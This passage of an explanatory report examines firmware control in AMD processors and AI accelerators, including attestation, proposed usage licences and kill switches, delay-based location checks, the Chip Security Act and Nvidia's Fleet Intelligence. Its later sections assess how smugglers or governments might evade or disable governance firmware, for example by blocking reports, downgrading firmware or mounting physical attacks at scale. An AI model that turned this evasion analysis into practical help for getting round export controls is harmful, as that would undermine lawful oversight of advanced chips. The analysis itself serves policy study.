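AMD's larger open-source project is the Open-Source Silicon Initialization Library (openSIL), which coreboot or a commercial BIOS can use. AMD plans to replace AGESA with it. AGESA runs after the PSP has done its first work, and initialises the processor and the hardware around it. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Initial openSIL Open-Source CPU Silicon Initialization Code* reported the first release, in June 2023.

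The early versions of openSIL were demonstrations for selected boards. Phoronix's *AMD Reveals Latest Plans For Open-Source openSIL With Replacing AGESA* (2024) reports that AMD engineer Paul Grimes said the sixth generation of EPYC, based on Zen 6, would be the first with a fully tested version. In early 2025, AMD was late with two further demonstrations, for its Phoenix and Turin processors. It told developers these were sample code and not for everyday use, according to TechPowerUp (2025).

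Later that year, AMD's chief firmware architect, Raj Kapoor, gave a more detailed schedule. Wccftech's *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen “Medusa” CPUs* lists the Venice server processors for 2026 and the Medusa PC processors for the first half of 2027. AMD (2026) announced on 21 May that it had begun to increase production of Venice, so the 2026 date looks plausible. AMD usually publishes the source about three months after a product goes on sale, so the public code may come some months after the first machines.

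Wccftech's *AMD openSIL “Open-Source” Firmware Lands On AM5 Motherboards, Prepped For Zen 6* reports that independent developers have coreboot and openSIL working without waiting for Zen 6. They run on the MSI PRO B850-P, an ordinary motherboard for current Ryzen processors. The code is public, so other developers can adapt it to more boards. This is progress for Libreboot's campaigners, who had complained that free firmware ran only on machines many years old.

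openSIL does not open the PSP, however. It is a library for the BIOS, and coreboot still needs AMD's signed PSP files on such a board. coreboot's *AMD firmware_binaries Repository* collects them under a simpler licence that AMD wrote for its closed binaries. The licence makes the files easier to use legally but does not provide their source code.

In *AMD Just Referenced Zen 6 Ryzen Medusa CPUs For The First Time*, HotHardware expects openSIL to give AMD's customers, including end users, more control. End users will gain that control only on machines whose makers have not locked the BIOS with their own key.

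## What control firmware do AI accelerators have, and what has been proposed?

AI accelerators are chips built to train or run AI models, and most are graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres. They contain small control processors that, like the ME and the PSP, run only firmware the vendor has signed. Recent accelerators also hold a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed using these features to check where a chip is, make its owner renew a licence to use it, report what it computes, or disable it remotely.

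In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China and other restricted countries. Location checks are one way to comply with it. Usage licences, workload reports and remote disabling are still proposals.

### Control processors in data-centre GPUs

In a server with a GPU, the main processor boots first, and its operating system then loads a driver, the program that manages the GPU. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, used to do most of this management in the driver. Since the Turing generation of 2018, its GPUs have had a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small core that can take over much of the work of initialising and managing the chip.

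The driver copies the GSP's firmware from the server's disk to the GPU, which checks Nvidia's signature before running it. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, but kept the GSP firmware closed. Even Nouveau, a free driver that volunteers developed independently, uses Nvidia's signed firmware on recent GPUs.

AMD's accelerators have their own PSP, which verifies the firmware for other parts of the chip. AMD's Linux driver is open source, but the firmware is not. Owners of either company's products can therefore read and change the driver but not the firmware.

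Nvidia added attestation to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It is part of confidential computing, a set of features with the same purpose as AMD's SEV. An attestation check has four steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each GPU a unique private key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The person checking the GPU sends it a nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
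3. The GPU measures its firmware and signs the measurements together with the nonce.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

A valid report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running known firmware, but not where the GPU is or which model someone is training on it.

| Part of the system | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The firmware's code and signing keys | Vendor |
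| Certificates and reference values for attestation | Vendor |
| Which of the vendor's firmware versions to install | Owner, unless the chip refuses older versions |
| The server's operating system and network connection | Owner |
| Physical access to the GPU | Owner |

A cloud company often owns the GPUs, and the customers who rent them have much less control than the owner does. A GPU normally reaches the internet only through the server, so the owner can stop it from sending reports by blocking the connection. The ME, by contrast, has its own path to the network controller.

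### Usage licences and remote disabling

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They proposed giving each AI chip a secure module that checks for approved firmware and a valid operating licence. They noted that many chips already had much of the necessary technology, but that it would need strengthening against determined owners.

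Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined two mechanisms the same month in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One, the "fixed set", would limit how many chips an owner can join with fast connections, which would make it harder to build a supercomputer from exported parts. The other was offline licensing, which could work like this:

1. A regulator signs a licence for one particular chip and a certain amount of computing.
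2. The chip's firmware checks the signature with a public key built into the chip.
3. The firmware counts how much of the allowance the owner has used.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

The chip needs no internet connection for this, because the owner can load the licence as a file. Nvidia already uses a version of this idea commercially in its software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, which obtains a licence from a server and reduces performance without one.

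James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that a vendor could add through a firmware update. The chip would need to verify its firmware, refuse older versions and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggested to him that the H100 had all three. Unless the chip refuses older versions, an owner could reinstall firmware that doesn't require a licence. Intel's ME 11 chipsets lack this protection. Petrie accepted that his design would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but thought these would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

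A licence can also serve as a remote off switch, because a regulator can disable the chip by refusing the next renewal. A regulator could instead send a direct command to shut down. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow chips that are misbehaving or in restricted places.

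A smuggler can block a shutdown command by unplugging the network cable, but a chip that needs a licence stops when the licence expires, even offline. Licences are therefore riskier for lawful owners, whose chips would also stop if the regulator's system broke down or a government withheld renewals for political reasons.

### Checking what a chip computes

Attestation of workloads would let a developer prove what it had used its chips for, such as a training run below an agreed size. Today's attestation covers the firmware, so this would need additional records. Yonadav Shavit (2023) described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

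1. While a model trains, the chip occasionally stores a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that the training adjusts.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data, the program and the intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector collects the stored hashes from a sample of chips.
4. The developer shows that its record accounts for those hashes, and the inspector repeats parts of the training to check.

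The hashes do not reveal the model to the inspector, but the later checks require a way to examine the training record without leaking it. Inspectors must also know where the chips are, which is one reason supporters of stronger controls care about location.

In their 2025 papers on *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or FlexHEG, Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed adding a separate "guarantee processor" to an accelerator, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor would monitor the accelerator's work and could enforce rules that the parties to an agreement update later. Two governments might use it to verify each other's compliance with limits on AI training without revealing their models.

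The whole FlexHEG system would be open source, so outsiders could audit it, as EFF wanted Intel to allow in 2017. Owners would still lack the control that Libreboot wants, because a processor that enforces an agreement cannot let its owner replace the code. The design also needs new hardware, so it would not affect chips already in use.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides location methods into three groups: the device reports its own position, or a checker either infers it from the layout of the network or measures a delay. Satellite positioning belongs to the first group, but it works poorly inside buildings and an owner can feed the receiver false signals. Network addresses are also easy to disguise. Most proposals for AI chips therefore rely on delay.

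Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own key. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. If the signal travels at speed v and the reply arrives after time t, the distance d is at most

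d = v × t / 2

because the signal has to go there and back.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds (ms) after sending a request. Light travels about 200 km per ms in ordinary optical fibre, so the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. The island of Hainan in southern China is more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

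The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If signing takes 4 ms, only 6 ms remain for the round trip, and the limit in fibre falls to 600 km. But a checker should subtract those 4 ms only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports mandatory checks, says that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip could be. An unexpectedly large area would be suspicious. For a smuggled chip to appear closer to the server than it is, someone near the server would need to answer with the chip's private key, the kind of secret that Buhren and Krachenfels extracted from AMD's server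 processors.

The server has to be fairly close to the chip for the result to be useful. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1 ms to show that a chip had not crossed into China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish most countries, but not to find a particular building.

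### China and the H20

Proposals to track chips caused a dispute with China before any law required tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July the White House said the government should explore location verification. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules.

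The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a secret or built-in way to disable a GPU would be a single point of failure that criminals and hostile governments could exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to access encrypted communications and had security flaws.

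Nvidia's denial is consistent with the known facts. The H20 is a Hopper chip, and Hopper's built-in attestation can support a location check, but this does not mean that the H20's firmware performs one or accepts a shutdown command. However, as with the ME, outsiders cannot easily confirm the denial.

### Nvidia's location software

By December 2025 Nvidia had developed its own location software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software estimates where a chip is, using the GPU's confidential-computing features and the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

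Nvidia presented the product, called Fleet Intelligence, as a tool for monitoring GPU performance in several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, they never put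 this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the assurance.

Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's own product makes it believable. Researchers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on the H100. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because demonstrations with cooperative owners do not show how well a system would work against smugglers.

Nvidia changed its policy after a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how the scandal increased support in both parties for tighter export controls.

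On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

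Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free. Unlike the ME, it is a program that the customer installs on the server, so an owner who controls the server can remove it, although the GPU's signed firmware makes its answers hard to forge. Nvidia therefore has to rely on its contracts with customers and on noticing when chips stop reporting. A smuggler who buys through a shell company and then disappears has little reason to respect the contract, but the missing reports could alert investigators sooner.

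### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, the sponsor, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version of the Act on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0.

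Huizenga then offered the bill as an addition to the annual defence legislation. His text of 28 June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre AI chip that someone exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose among these options, and vary them by region and company:

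- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a restricted country

The location check is the only named option that depends on the chip's firmware or software. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but expensive, and best suited to high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI. CSET concluded in September 2026 that location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

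The Act would not apply to chips in the United States or to ordinary main processors, so it would not affect the ME or the PSP in a PC. It also does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. Location checks would therefore have to use what accelerators already contain, mainly signed firmware and attestation keys.

The June text of the Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit Nvidia from building one. Under that text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do outside a permitted area. The text also leaves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws unchanged. Opponents go too far when they claim that the Act requires a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*,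 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, also goes too far when it says the Act explicitly forbids one.

The bill has become slower and less strict since 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original deadlines with those of the March version, and the June text keeps the longer ones:

| Requirement | May 2025 | June 2026 |
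|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reporting of suspected diversion or tampering | Rules within 180 days | Rules within one year, but reporting is optional for Commerce to include |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them within two years of the assessment |

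If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones in December 2030. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects that regular inspections give owners time to move incriminating equipment, and would prefer random ones. Her criticism of the wording is reasonable, though Commerce could still order unannounced visits.

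Commerce could also waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and national security and if foreign chips not covered by the law were widely available. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would need ten additional full-time staff and cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate leaves out most of what a mechanism might cost chipmakers, because the budget office does not count export licence conditions as mandates on business.

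By July, Senate leaders planned to include the Act in their defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, agreed on 3 December. People familiar with the negotiations said the bill had changed very little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but the Act had a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

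Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. According to Infobae, the law would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would let officials learn that a chip had reached China but give them no way to turn it off. Under Foster's plan, officials could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, much as the CNAS and RAND researchers suggested in 2024.

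## Would owners of AI accelerators resist such firmware, and could they disable it?

Most lawful owners of AI accelerators would probably tolerate a location check, because it would burden them little and they depend on the vendor for their next order. Smugglers and some governments would resist, and they have far more money and skill than the volunteers who worked on disabling the ME. It is uncertain whether they could disable the firmware, because most of it does not exist yet. The evidence comes mainly from PCs and from a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021.

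### Six differences from a PC

Governance firmware runs in an accelerator and reports on or restricts the accelerator's location or use to enforce a law, licence or agreement. The table's entries for accelerators are partly inference.

| | PCs with the ME or PSP | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Hundreds of millions of people and organisations | A few cloud companies own a large share; smaller cloud companies, AI developers and governments own the rest |
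| Can it start without the firmware? | Only with ME versions 1 to 5 | Recent Nvidia GPUs need signed firmware, but a governance function could be separate from it |
| Gaps in the signature check | Intel did not check that all the code was present; AMD did not sign its tables of files | Less well known; the H100 appears to refuse older firmware |
| Use to the owner | Some, such as remote repair and disk encryption | Little, apart from the attestation it relies on |
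| Exemptions | Intel's HAP bit and Dell's factory option | Chips inside the United States, under the Chip Security Act |
| Other suppliers | AMD has the PSP; POWER and some ARM machines have neither processor | AMD, Google and Amazon also design accelerators, but US law covers their exports too; it does not bind Chinese suppliers such as Huawei |

### Why many owners would comply

The people who reverse-engineered the ME had bought their own laptops, owed Intel nothing and could publish whatever they found. A cloud company has contracts with Nvidia, needs its support and updates, and wants to buy its next generation of chips. Nvidia can therefore punish a customer without any technical measure. For example, The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale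 list after some shipment inspections were obstructed.

Large buyers of PCs mostly avoided a public fight with Intel. Dell's customers asked for a factory option, and Google's engineers worked around the ME on their own boards. Large buyers of accelerators would probably also negotiate before trying anything technical.

Owners of AI accelerators would also have more to lose by tampering with the firmware. A failed experiment with me_cleaner might ruin an old ThinkPad, but a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. If a company owns 10,000 GPUs worth $30,000 each and tampering ruins 1% of them, it loses 100 × $30,000 = $3 million, before any legal penalty. A company whose chips are where they should be would gain almost nothing from tampering.

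Concentrated ownership helps enforcement less than it appears to, because the Chip Security Act would not affect the chips that the largest American cloud companies run in the United States. It would apply to their data centres abroad, foreign neoclouds and many smaller buyers. Nvidia does not deal with all of these owners directly. Huang told the senators that smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

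A contract binds only the company that signs it. Neoclouds must now install Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for those that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Why others would resist harder

The owners most likely to resist are those that governance firmware is meant to catch. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. That is about 20 times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers.

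Nvidia describes the problem as much smaller. In October 2026 it told *MIT Technology Review* that the authorities and the press had found only "insignificant" diversion, tiny compared with China's existing capacity, Infobae reports. The two claims do not directly contradict each other, because Epoch tried to estimate all hidden shipments, while Nvidia referred to the cases that had been found.

Fernholz also describes an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found traces in the published weights of Chinese models that he attributes to training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not let Nvidia export these chips to China. The traces suggest that leading Chinese developers want the chips badly enough to go to some trouble to use them. The traces do not prove smuggling, because the developers may have trained the models in data centres outside China.

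By comparison, the opponents of the ME and the PSP had tiny budgets. Corna was a student when he wrote me_cleaner, and the equipment that Buhren and his colleagues used against AMD's server processors cost about $42. A government could employ hundreds of engineers and buy chips to destroy in experiments. It could also keep its results secret, so a vendor might never hear that an attack had succeeded, whereas Intel and AMD learned what to fix from the findings that volunteers published.

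Owners also have more reason to resist a restriction than to remove a feature they don't want. Someone who never used AMT could leave it in place without noticing any loss, but a usage licence can stop the owner's machine from working. Lawful owners would therefore probably object more to licences than to location checks, especially if a foreign government issued the licences.

### Resistance without hacking

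Some buyers would avoid the firmware instead of attacking it. A government can tell its companies not to buy chips that it suspects of containing a tracking function, and China's summons to Nvidia over the H20 showed how quickly such a suspicion can become official. Buyers can also switch to a supplier outside American control if its chips are good enough. The Chip Security Act evidently allows for this, since it makes the availability of foreign chips one of the conditions for a waiver.

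Renting is another way around the restriction. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, some Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A location check would correctly show that such a chip was in Malaysia, for example, so the customer would have no reason to interfere with the check.

Sam Bresnick of CSET told TechCrunch that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies the chips in mainland China and then let them use them freely in Malaysia. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to several Southeast Asian countries. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate chip rentals. Without such rules, better location checks would probably lead some buyers of smuggled chips to rent instead.

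### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because other people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners perform large numbers of calculations in return for coins. Nvidia responded with a limit that roughly halved the mining speed of its new gaming cards, and offered miners a separate range of products.

In March 2021 Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on one model. Later that year mining programs recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limit lost its main purpose.

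The NiceHash release came about 15 months after the limit was announced, or a quarter of an accelerator's life if it stays useful for five years. Supporters of export controls might consider such a delay worthwhile, because they want to preserve an American lead. But they could not rely on the restriction to last as long as the chip remained valuable.

Three features of the mining case made resistance likely. Miners could earn twice as much from the same card by removing the limit. They had usually bought the card in a shop and had no contract with Nvidia about how to use it. And once one programmer had succeeded, everyone else could download the result.

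The first and third of these would also apply to a badly designed usage licence. They apply less to a location check, which does not slow the chip. The mining limit also had to distinguish mining from other calculations, whereas a location check only requires a signed reply. A rule against large training runs would be more like the mining limit, because the chip or an inspector would have to recognise a forbidden kind of work.

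### Could a determined owner disable it?

Whether owners could disable such firmware depends on its function. They can easily stop location reports, though Nvidia may notice. A licence also works offline and is harder to bypass.

me_cleaner worked because the ME needed only a small part of its firmware to start a PC, and the hardware did not check for the rest. A chip designer who knows that history could make the governance function part of the code that starts the accelerator. This would close the gap that me_cleaner used, but any fault in the function could then stop a lawful owner's chip. Nvidia's GPUs are also in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, as Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out. A function that every Nvidia product shared could therefore cause failures far outside AI data centres.

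Accelerators may be better protected against firmware downgrades than ME 11 and the first EPYC servers were. If Petrie is right that the H100 refuses older versions, Nvidia could permanently close a flaw on any chip that receives the update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

The firmware may well contain serious flaws, since small teams found them in both the ME and the PSP. The effort needed to exploit a flaw matters as much as its existence, because attackers can repeat a purely software-based attack on any number of chips, while a physical attack takes work on each machine.

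Petrie thought that physical attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A rough calculation shows why this might not deter a government. Assume that an attack on a server with eight accelerators takes four hours, about what the Berlin team needed to prepare an AMD server:

- Two million chips fill 2,000,000 / 8 = 250,000 servers.
- At four hours each, the work takes 1,000,000 hours.
- A full-time worker provides about 2,000 hours a year, so 500 people could finish in a year.

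There may be no equally easy attack on accelerators, and secure enclosures could make each attempt much slower. But the calculation suggests that labour alone would not stop a state. Labour would be a bigger obstacle for a small smuggling company, which would need specialists and could not afford to ruin many chips. Governance firmware would probably work best against ordinary companies and small smugglers, and worst against a government that had already obtained the hardware.

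### What Nvidia and the supporters of tracking say

In its August 2025 post, Nvidia compared a GPU with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejected phone functions such as remote wipe, which some people had suggested as a model for GPUs, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. Nvidia preferred open software for diagnostics and monitoring, used with the customer's "knowledge and consent". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs as U.S. mulls* notes that the post appeared in English and Chinese, so Nvidia was probably trying to reassure its Chinese customers as well as persuade American politicians.

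Nvidia's new policy fits only part of that argument. Fleet Intelligence is software, and the customer knows about it, but a foreign neocloud can no longer decline it without breaking Nvidia's rules. Nvidia has also become more willing to support limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard calls a notable shift. By then, one commercial reason to resist tracking had weakened, since Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero, according to its August 2026 report.

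Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Fleet Intelligence would help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. His description is reasonable, because the tool depends on somebody investigating when a chip disappears.

Supporters of tracking point to the failures of the present system. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) describes large-scale smuggling as undermining the export controls and assesses location verification as a way to enforce them. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that the scandal at Nvidia had won over some of his colleagues, and that he expected heavy political pressure on companies to verify where their chips were. His plan for compulsory licences shows that some supporters see location checks as a first step.

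Civil-liberties groups have played a much smaller part in this dispute than chipmakers, lawmakers and security think tanks. They might ask for what EFF demanded from Intel in 2017, which was documentation, code that outsiders can audit, and a way to turn off whatever the owner does not need. This is an inference from EFF's view of PCs. Companies usually own data centres, and the privacy of the people who use their services raises different questions from the privacy of someone with a laptop.

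### Which remedies would help?

The record of the ME and the PSP suggests four ways to make governance firmware more acceptable. The table gives a judgement about who would benefit from each.

| Remedy | Whom it would help most | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow function | Lawful owners who fear a remote shutdown | Governments that expect the vendor to add functions later |
| Published code with reproducible builds | Security researchers and owners with technical staff | Free-software developers who want to run their own version |
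| An outside audit | Companies that cannot analyse the code themselves | Anyone who distrusts the auditor |
| No secret exemption | Buyers who fear a hidden switch | Foreign buyers, as long as chips in the United States are openly exempt |

None of these would satisfy a smuggler, who objects to being caught.

A location check needs little more than a signed reply to a server's message. If the firmware does only that, Nvidia's objections to kill switches do not apply to it. But the ME also began with one job, and Intel kept adding others. A vendor that can sign updates can likewise add functions to an accelerator's firmware, and protection against older firmware then prevents the owner from returning to the version he originally accepted. A contract or law that forbids new functions would give him some assurance, though a foreign government might not trust either.

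**Published code.** Reproducible builds could work better on accelerators than on PCs. Nvidia's driver loads the GSP firmware from the server's disk, so an owner could compare the file with his own build without opening the machine. If the vendor published enough detail, the owner could also compare his build with the measurement in the GPU's attestation report. A match would be evidence that the GPU had loaded the same code, which a copy of a PC's flash chip cannot show. He would still have to trust the ROM and the circuits that take the measurement.

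Publishing the firmware's source code would help attackers somewhat, but less than it might seem. Researchers found many of the ME's flaws without its source code, and a government could analyse the firmware binary in the same way.

Nvidia accepts outside audits in principle, since its post lists "independent validation" among the requirements for secure products. Intel commissions reviews and decides what to publish. That may satisfy a corporate customer, but the Chinese government would not accept the same arrangement from Nvidia. In an agreement between governments, each side would probably insist on choosing some of the auditors and checking samples of the hardware.

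Governance firmware should not have a secret exemption. Intel left the HAP bit undocumented, and outsiders found it within about two years of the first ME 11 machines. A hidden switch that disabled governance firmware would threaten the firmware's purpose much more, because the people it was meant to restrain would have the most reason to look for the switch. Discovery would also confirm other buyers' fears. A public exemption, such as the Act's for chips inside the United States, avoids the secrecy but still treats customers unequally.

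### Can owners have an off switch?

EFF's most important demand, a supported way to disable the engine, is also the hardest to reconcile with enforcement, because a usage licence can't restrict an owner who can turn it off and keep using the chip. The vendor can let owners disable diagnostics, performance monitoring or remote repair, but not the restriction itself.

A location check leaves more room for compromise, because it produces evidence instead of stopping the chip. Even there, a free choice would make the evidence much weaker. Suppose a vendor has sold 100,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, and every diverted chip stops reporting. Among the 99,000 lawful chips, some also stop, because of faults, maintenance or the owner's choice. The share of missing chips that smugglers have diverted is

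1,000 / (1,000 + 99,000 × s)

where s is the proportion of lawful chips that stop reporting.

If s is 2%, 1,980 of the missing chips are lawful, and about one missing chip in three is diverted. If an off switch is available and 30% of lawful owners use it, 29,700 lawful chips are missing, and only about one missing chip in 31 is diverted. Investigators would have to check 15 times as many lawful chips to find the same diverted ones.

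Enforcement could continue even if owners could switch the firmware off, provided that those who did so had to register the chip as switched off and accept regular inspections. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows something like this, since it lists audits as an alternative to location checks and lets Commerce vary the method by company. However, Commerce would choose the method, and inspections cost more. A cloud company with one large data centre might still prefer inspections to firmware it could not read, but a company with a few chips at each of many sites probably would not.
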